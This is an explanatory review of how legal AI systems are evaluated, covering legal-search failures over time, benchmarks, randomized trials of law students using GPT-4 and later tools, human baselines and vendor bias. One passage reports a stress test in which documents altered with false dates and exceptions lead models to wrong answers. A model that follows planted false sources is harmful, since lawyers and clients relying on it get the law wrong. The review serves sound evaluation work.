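Legal search tools often look for passages close in meaning to the question. This works poorly when the law has changed, because an overruled decision and its replacement usually discuss the same facts in similar words. De Martim (2026), in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, calls the failure to reconstruct the law as it stood on a given date "diachronic blindness". This failure can affect statutes too, since courts may reinterpret a statute whose text hasn't changed.

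Sometimes a court abandons an earlier decision without announcing it. In such cases, de Martim argues that a search system should rely on an authority that recognizes the change or flag the point for a lawyer, rather than silently infer that the old decision has lost its force. This is sensible advice for mapping case law too. The article is a theoretical survey, mainly about legislation, and it contains no test of how often real systems make this mistake.

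A search can also return a source that is wrong about the current law. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union act affects another, for instance by repealing it or extending its validity. A language model helped write the questions. The tested models answered without documents, with the correct documents, and with altered ones. The alterations included changed dates and exceptions that pointed toward a wrong answer.

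| Model | No documents | Correct documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |

Guessing would score 25%, so the altered documents led the models to wrong answers. The two larger models scored higher than Qwen-3 8B with correct documents but lower with altered ones. Molfetta and colleagues conclude that the models rely too much on text that looks authoritative, even when they are allowed to disregard it.

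That conclusion is partly unfair to the models, because a lawyer who received an official document with a false date would probably be misled too. But Gemini 2.5 Flash answered many of these questions correctly without any documents and then changed its answers when given the false ones. For mapping, a fairer test would put in the case file both the opinion in *Marsh* and a genuine but outdated source, such as a 2015 practice guide that recommends *Lowell*. A careful lawyer would notice that the guide is older than the decision, so it is reasonable to expect the same of a model.

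### Following a line of decisions in Brazil

*LegalVis* (Resck, Ponciano and colleagues, 2022) is the closest thing to a working map. It is a visual tool that shows decisions over time and connects them with the short, numbered precedents that Brazil's Supreme Court can issue to bind lower courts and public bodies. The user starts with an overview, selects a date and a precedent, and opens a decision with the relevant paragraphs highlighted. Lawyers could use the same format to check a language model's map, since they could trace every placement to a passage.

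The tool also looks for decisions that could have cited a precedent but didn't. Six legal experts gave feedback on the tool. Its classifier, which is much simpler than current language models, was 96% accurate in the researchers' evaluation, but the positions were known in advance because the court had already written the precedents.

High accuracy on labeled decisions doesn't show how many relevant decisions a system misses among unlabeled ones. In *Empirical analysis of binding precedent efficiency in Brazilian Supreme Court*, Tinarrage, Ennes and colleagues (2025) trained models on decisions that cite a binding precedent, then used them to search 634,068 decisions for similar cases. Most of these decisions had no labels, so the researchers couldn't calculate recall for the full collection. Instead, they read samples of the results and examined how the number of similar cases changed over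 time.

The comparison by Tinarrage and colleagues resembles the 12-decision example. Models that used only word frequencies scored slightly better than neural networks on standard measures, but missed some important legal events that the neural networks detected. They also describe research on the US Supreme Court in which citations to an important decision tended to rise, peak and then decline. A new leading case has had little time to collect citations, so a map that ranked decisions by citation count could put *Price* above *Marsh*.

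### Judging a finished report

Two other benchmarks include tasks that resemble mapping. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* prompted models to discuss the different doctrinal positions, if any, and cite decisions of the high courts. But the prompt called for short answers, which left little room to show how a line of cases had developed.

*LegalRewardBench* includes reports on how Chinese courts have decided similar cases, which come closer to mapping the case law. However, it tests automatic judges rather than the models that write the reports. Each judge must pick which of two answers annotators confirmed as better. Claude Opus 4.7 chose correctly in 82.7% of the pairs in the writing category, compared with 86.9% over the whole benchmark.

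Only 28 of the 124 writing pairs are similar-case reports, and the paper gives no separate result for them. An accuracy of about 83% on 28 pairs would have a margin of error of roughly 14 points. The pairs were also fairly easy, because the researchers kept only those with a clear difference in quality. The human annotators for writing tasks could read an automatic scorer's reasons before deciding, so their agreement with it is weaker evidence that the labels are right.

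Giving Claude Opus 4.7 a reference answer raised its overall accuracy by 5 points but its accuracy on writing by less than 3. Giving an automatic judge an expert's map of the case law may therefore help it only modestly. The judge could still do the routine check of which decisions appear and where, while an expert checks whether the map states the current law correctly.

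## Comparing systems and lawyers across task types

Suppose system A scores 90 out of 100 on drafting and 50 on precedent search, while system B scores 50 on drafting and 90 on precedent search. Both average 70, although neither scores close to 70 on either task. For a legal-aid office whose requests are 80% drafting and 20% precedent search, A would average 82 and B 58. If the office could afford both, it could use A for drafting and B for precedent search, which would raise the average to 90.

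Statisticians call this an interaction between system and task type, meaning that the gap between the systems depends on the task. One way to measure it is to subtract A's lead on precedent search from A's lead on drafting:

$$(90 - 50) - (50 - 90) = 80$$

If A led by 10 points on both types, the interaction would be zero, and the average would at least identify the better system.

Averaging also treats a point on the drafting rubric as worth the same as a point on the search rubric. Suppose the evaluator rewrites the search rubric so that any neatly formatted list earns 40 points and the old criteria account for the other 60. If every list is neat, A's search score rises from 50 to 70 and B's from 90 to 94. A now averages 80 and B 72, although none of the answers has changed.

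The evaluator could instead report how often each system beats the same group of lawyers, but a high win rate on search might only mean that the lawyers were poor researchers.

### Reporting a profile

A more informative comparison gives the gap between the systems for each task type, with a margin of error. The invented results below assume 40 tasks of each type and the same variation in scores as in the earlier example of matched tasks.

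| Task type | A's score minus B's | Margin | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | +8 | ±5.7 | A is better |
| Document review | +3 | ±5.7 | Undecided |
| Concept explanation | −1 | ±5.7 | Undecided |
| Precedent search | −9 | ±5.7 | B is better |
| Case-law mapping | −4 | ±5.7 | Undecided |

The average gap is only 0.6 points, so reporting the average alone would hide two clear differences. Document review is "undecided" because A's true lead could be anywhere from about −3 to +9 points, so there may still be a real difference.

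The margins are wider than the 4.3 points needed for a single comparison. With five independent comparisons at the usual 95% level, two equally good systems would have a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of appearing to differ on at least one type. Using 99% margins reduces that chance to about 5%.

A change in a lead between task types (an interaction) is harder to detect than the lead itself. A's lead changes by 17 points between drafting and search. If the two types use separate case files, the 95% margin of error for that change is about 6 points, so a change of 5 points could easily be chance. Measuring the change as precisely as a single lead takes twice as many tasks of each type.

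The profile should also list disqualified answers by task type. A system with none in 40 tasks may still be unsafe, because a system that gives disqualified answers 7% of the time would give none in 40 tasks about one time in twenty.

### One dispute and five tasks in India

For *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India*, Rahul Hemrajani gave five models and a lawyer the same invented dispute, in which a customer finds an insect in a drink. The lawyer had one year of experience and up to six hours for each task. Fifty law students rated the answers for helpfulness, accuracy and comprehensiveness without knowing who had written them.

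| Task | Highest rated | How the lawyer did |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize the case file | Claude 3 | Slightly below every model |
| Advise the client by email | GPT-4 | Below every model |
| Draft a consumer complaint | Claude 3 | Close behind Claude 3 |
| Find at least five relevant cases | The lawyer | First on all three criteria |
| Draft a judgment | Claude 3 | Below every model on accuracy and comprehensiveness |

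Legal research was the models' weak point. A manual check found that every case they cited was either invented or inapplicable. This finding is stronger evidence than the students' ratings because it doesn't depend on their preferences.

The result is out of date. Hemrajani selected the models in April 2024, and only Gemini could access the internet. In Vals AI's October 2025 study, all four products outscored the lawyers on legal research.

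The rest of the table is weaker evidence, because each row compares one answer per model with one answer by one lawyer. Students found the lawyer's summary too brief, although the instructions asked for a single page. Hemrajani suggests that the models' more detailed answers had raised their expectations. The lawyer also did well on one of the two drafting tasks, the complaint and the judgment, and badly on the other, so a single task can't represent a whole type.

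### Different strengths on Harvey's benchmark

Harvey released its Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) write in *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* that the tasks mirror how large law firms assign and review work. They cover 24 practice areas, and an answer passes only if it meets every required criterion.

Harvey's own results, in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (2026), come from tasks it had kept private. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 7.1%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 5.4%, GPT-5.5 2.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.8%. The order changed when Harvey divided the practice areas into three groups of equal size:

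- Claude Opus 4.7 led in corporate transactions and funds, where much of the work is synthesis and analysis.
- GPT-5.5 led in regulated industries and emerging companies, which involve more searching for information.
- Claude Sonnet 4.6 led in privacy, tax and private-client work, which often requires comparing documents with statutes.

The researchers also recorded how the models worked. Claude Opus 4.7 spent more of its time drafting and often rechecked and revised its work, and it scored higher on drafting. GPT-5.5 searched more documents and scored higher on research. Which model does better seems to depend on the type of task, but the article gives no separate scores for drafting and research, and the three groups are areas of law rather than types of task.

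The differences may also come from very few tasks. If the groups contain equal numbers of tasks, GPT-5.5 passed at most 6.3% of the tasks in the group it led. In a set of 120 tasks, its overall pass rate of 2.1% would mean passing two or three. Harvey graded each answer several times, but that doesn't increase the number of tasks.

Runs where the model checked and revised its draft scored 1.5 points higher on average, while runs with no later review scored 1.2 points lower. Better models may revise more, so these figures don't show that telling a weak model to revise would help. Grupen and colleagues conclude that the strongest products will combine several models. That follows if the differences between models are real, but the conclusion also favors the commercial interests of a company that builds on other companies' models.

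The systems differed in cost and speed as well as quality. Claude Opus 4.7 cost about $51 and took 22 minutes per task, while GPT-5.5 cost about a third as much. Gemini 3.5 Flash finished in under six minutes. A profile for buyers should include cost and time for each task type.

### Good answers and useful help

A high score for a model's answer doesn't show how much the model would help a lawyer. The lawyer might have written an equally good answer alone, or might need an hour to check it. A flawed draft can still save time if its faults are easy to find.

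In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) tested two kinds of AI assistance on 206 law students reviewing legal complaints. AI highlighting cut review time by 30% without reducing the measured quality of the students' work. One-sentence AI summaries made no measurable difference, and highlighting with summaries saved less time than highlighting alone. The summaries could have scored well if tested by themselves, even though they didn't measurably help the students. Two of the four researchers worked for Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI.

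Randomized trials measure this kind of help directly. They randomly assign who works with the tool, so the result can't be due to better lawyers choosing to use it.

### The trial with GPT-4

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, ran the first such trial of a language model in legal analysis. In the summer of 2023, 59 Minnesota law students completed four tasks after about two hours of training videos. One group used GPT-4 for a complaint and a contract, and the other used it for a handbook section and a client memo. A single researcher graded all the answers to a given task on a four-point scale, without knowing who had used GPT-4. Students timed themselves.

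| Task | Grade without GPT-4 | Grade with GPT-4 | Difference (95% interval) | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | 3.00 | 3.24 | +0.24 (0.07 to 0.41) | 32.1% |
| Complaint | 3.14 | 3.31 | +0.17 (−0.03 to 0.37) | 24.1% |
| Employee handbook section | 3.20 | 3.26 | +0.07 (−0.07 to 0.21) | 21.1% |
| Client memo | 2.92 | 2.85 | −0.07 (−0.34 to 0.18) | 11.8% |

GPT-4 saved time on every task, but only the contract showed a statistically significant improvement in quality. The instructions may have contributed to this. Students were told to imagine a client who wanted a low bill and to stop once the work was good enough to give to a supervisor, so they may have used GPT-4 to finish sooner rather than to write something better.

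It is uncertain whether GPT-4 helped more with some tasks than others. The gain was 0.31 larger on the contract than on the memo, with a margin of error of at least 0.31. Every student did the tasks in the same order, with the memo last, so tiredness could also explain why GPT-4 helped less with it.

Choi and colleagues conclude that weaker students gained the most on tasks where GPT-4 helped. Among students who wrote the complaint unaided, those who scored one grade point higher on their other unaided task scored, on average, 0.66 points higher on the complaint. Among students who used GPT-4, the difference was only 0.16 points, which suggests that GPT-4 narrowed the gap between strong and weak students.

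However, the lower figure may partly reflect less similar tasks. For students who wrote the complaint unaided, the other task was the contract, which is similar work. For those who used GPT-4, it was the handbook section or the memo. Without GPT-4, a student's grade on the memo barely predicted their grade on the handbook section. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed all the tasks predict each other equally well.

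### The trial with newer tools

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model designed to reason before answering, and vLex's Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves sources. In the study, 127 students from Michigan and Minnesota each did two tasks with o1-preview, two with Vincent AI and two without AI (Needham, 2025, *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*).

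Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* lists the six tasks: an email to a client, a memo, a nondisclosure agreement, a motion, a persuasive letter and an analysis of a complaint. Five are drafting tasks, so the trial doesn't measure how much AI helps with precedent search or case-law mapping. According to AEA RCT Registry's *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), law professors scored the work from 1 to 7 for accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism. Law360 reports that the grading was blind.

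Both tools clearly improved quality, unlike GPT-4 in the earlier trial. LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports, from the working paper, that quality on four of the six tasks rose by about 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent AI. On five tasks, o1-preview cut the time taken by 12% to 28% and Vincent AI by 14% to 37%.

Most of the improvement was in clarity, organization and professionalism. With o1-preview, the legal analysis was also better on three tasks, but the evidence on accuracy was mixed for both tools. Work done with o1-preview contained 11 hallucinations, while work done with Vincent AI contained 3, about the same number as students' work without AI.

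Neither tool improved the nondisclosure agreement, although GPT-4 had helped most with the contract in the earlier trial. Each trial included only one contract, so neither trial is enough to establish how much AI helps with contracts in general.

The published article reports that productivity rose by 50% to 130% on five tasks. The working paper had reported 34% to 140% for o1-preview and 38% to 115% for Vincent AI. The registry defines productivity as the quality score divided by minutes spent. This is a poor measure for legal work, because writing a memo that scores 2 in 10 minutes counts as twice as productive as writing one that scores 6 in an hour.

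The working paper's productivity figures are also higher than its average gains would suggest. Even if o1-preview's largest gain in quality (28%) and largest saving in time (28%) had come on the same task, productivity would have risen by only 78% (1.28/0.72). The reported figures are probably averages of each student's ratio of quality to time, which give extra weight to students who finished very quickly. Quality and time are therefore easier to interpret separately.

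The researchers registered the trial in December 2024, after the students had finished, so the registration can't show that they chose these measures in advance. Two law firms and the two law schools paid for the research. Schwarcz and colleagues disclose that OpenAI and vLex provided free access but no money.

### Working without AI afterwards

*Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (Bednar, Cleveland and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether using AI early in a project weakens a lawyer's own reasoning later. About 100 Minnesota law students received a packet of legal materials, and half of them used AI to write a memo synthesizing the law. Without AI, all the students then answered questions about the materials and wrote a second memo applying the law to a set of facts. Finally, they revised the second memo with AI.

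The AI group's first memos were 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, and took less time. Afterwards, these students understood the law as well as the other group did, although the researchers had expected them to do worse. They also wrote better second memos without AI. A good first memo may have given them a clearer view of the law.

When everyone revised with AI, weak memos improved and strong ones got worse. AI may have replaced careful analysis with blander text. But grades always involve some luck, so the highest-graded memos would tend to score lower the second time anyway. No group revised without AI, so it is unclear how much of the decline AI caused.

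All three trials tested students. Experienced lawyers might gain less because they have less room to improve, or more because they can spot errors more easily. Finding out would require testing practicing lawyers on each type of task.

### Choosing a fair human baseline

Comparisons with lawyers depend heavily on which lawyers take part and how they work. LawSites reports that lawyers in the 2025 contract-drafting study by LegalBenchmarks.ai spent nearly 13 minutes on each task. That may be normal for a standard clause, but it is short for a custom one. The contracts professors in the Stanford study had only about three minutes per answer.

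The lawyers in the Vals AI research study had two weeks, but a longer deadline doesn't guarantee more effort. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* points out that they apparently had no strong incentive to spend long on each question and no supervising partner to send weak answers back. If a firm's clients normally receive partner-reviewed work, the baseline should include that review.

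A sound baseline uses several lawyers who regularly do the type of work being tested, gives them the time and pay they would get from a client, and records how long they take. The Indian study shows that one lawyer is too few. If the baseline used specialists for one task type and beginners for another, a system would look stronger on the second type even if its answers were equally good on both.

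The right baseline also depends on who is choosing. A law firm should compare a model with its own lawyers, and ideally with those lawyers using the model. The tenant in the deposit dispute may not be able to get a lawyer. The relevant comparison is then with the letter the tenant would write alone, and a model that does worse than every lawyer could still help a great deal.

### Vendors who choose their tests

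Commercial comparisons often depend on vendors' cooperation. On its *Vendor Interest form*, Vals AI asks companies which skills they want it to evaluate. A company that enters only the tasks its product does best can look stronger than one that enters everything, so a fair comparison includes only tasks that both companies entered.

Vendors can also stay out of a study or withdraw from it. LexisNexis withdrew from the February 2025 Vals AI study, telling Artificial Lawyer that a major product upgrade had made the analysis outdated. Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* quotes a LawNext report that neither Thomson Reuters nor LexisNexis joined the October research study, and that vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication. The October study therefore shows little about the tools most lawyers use.

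Withdrawals can bias the results even if every vendor is honest. Suppose five products are equally good, each score has a standard error of 3 points, and the two lowest scorers withdraw. The remaining three scores will be about 1.7 points too high on average. That wouldn't erase the products' lead of 5 to 9 points over the lawyers in the research study, but it could matter if the lead were smaller. Evaluators should require vendors to agree before the run that their scores will be published, and should name any that withdraw.

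Vendors who test their own products have even more control. In *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard* (2026), Tyler Alexander of Thomson Reuters describes CoCoBench, a set of hundreds of tasks for evaluating the company's CoCounsel Legal. More than 100 legal experts contributed to it. The test usefully checks whether each cited source supports the claim attached to it. But Thomson Reuters doesn't consider a feature ready until it improves on this standard, so CoCounsel Legal will probably do better on CoCoBench than on tasks its developers have never used.

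In August 2026, Alexander reported that attorneys preferred CoCounsel Legal's answer to the expert-written reference on nearly 40% of 50 tasks. With so few tasks, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. CoCounsel Legal took under eight minutes per task, compared with an estimated six hours for a lawyer. Alexander doesn't state whether the attorneys knew which answer was CoCounsel Legal's, and gives no scores for competing products.

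Legaltech News' *Thomson Reuters Provides Benchmarking Data for Forthcoming LLM* (2026) reports that Thomson Reuters compared its own language model with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The company released the figures shortly before adding the model to CoCounsel Legal. An outside group would need to repeat the comparison on new tasks before a buyer could rely on it. Harvey made such outside testing easier by giving testers private tasks from its benchmark, though Harvey wrote the tasks itself.

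### Results that age quickly

Models often improve before a study of them appears. The GPT-4 trial took place in 2023, and its results appeared in November 2024. Students used o1-preview in late 2024, and the journal article about that study appeared in 2026. On Harvey's benchmark, the best model passed 7.1% of tasks in May 2026, and the leader of the Vals AI ranking passed 27.08% in November. Vals AI has modified the benchmark, so some of that rise may come from changes to the test.

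Evaluators can update a comparison when a new model appears if they have kept the tasks and the lawyers' answers. They can run the model on the same files and have blinded assessors compare its answers with the lawyers' earlier ones. This works as long as the tasks have stayed private and the date of the applicable law is fixed. Trials of lawyers working with AI are harder to update, because each new tool requires new participants who haven't seen the tasks.
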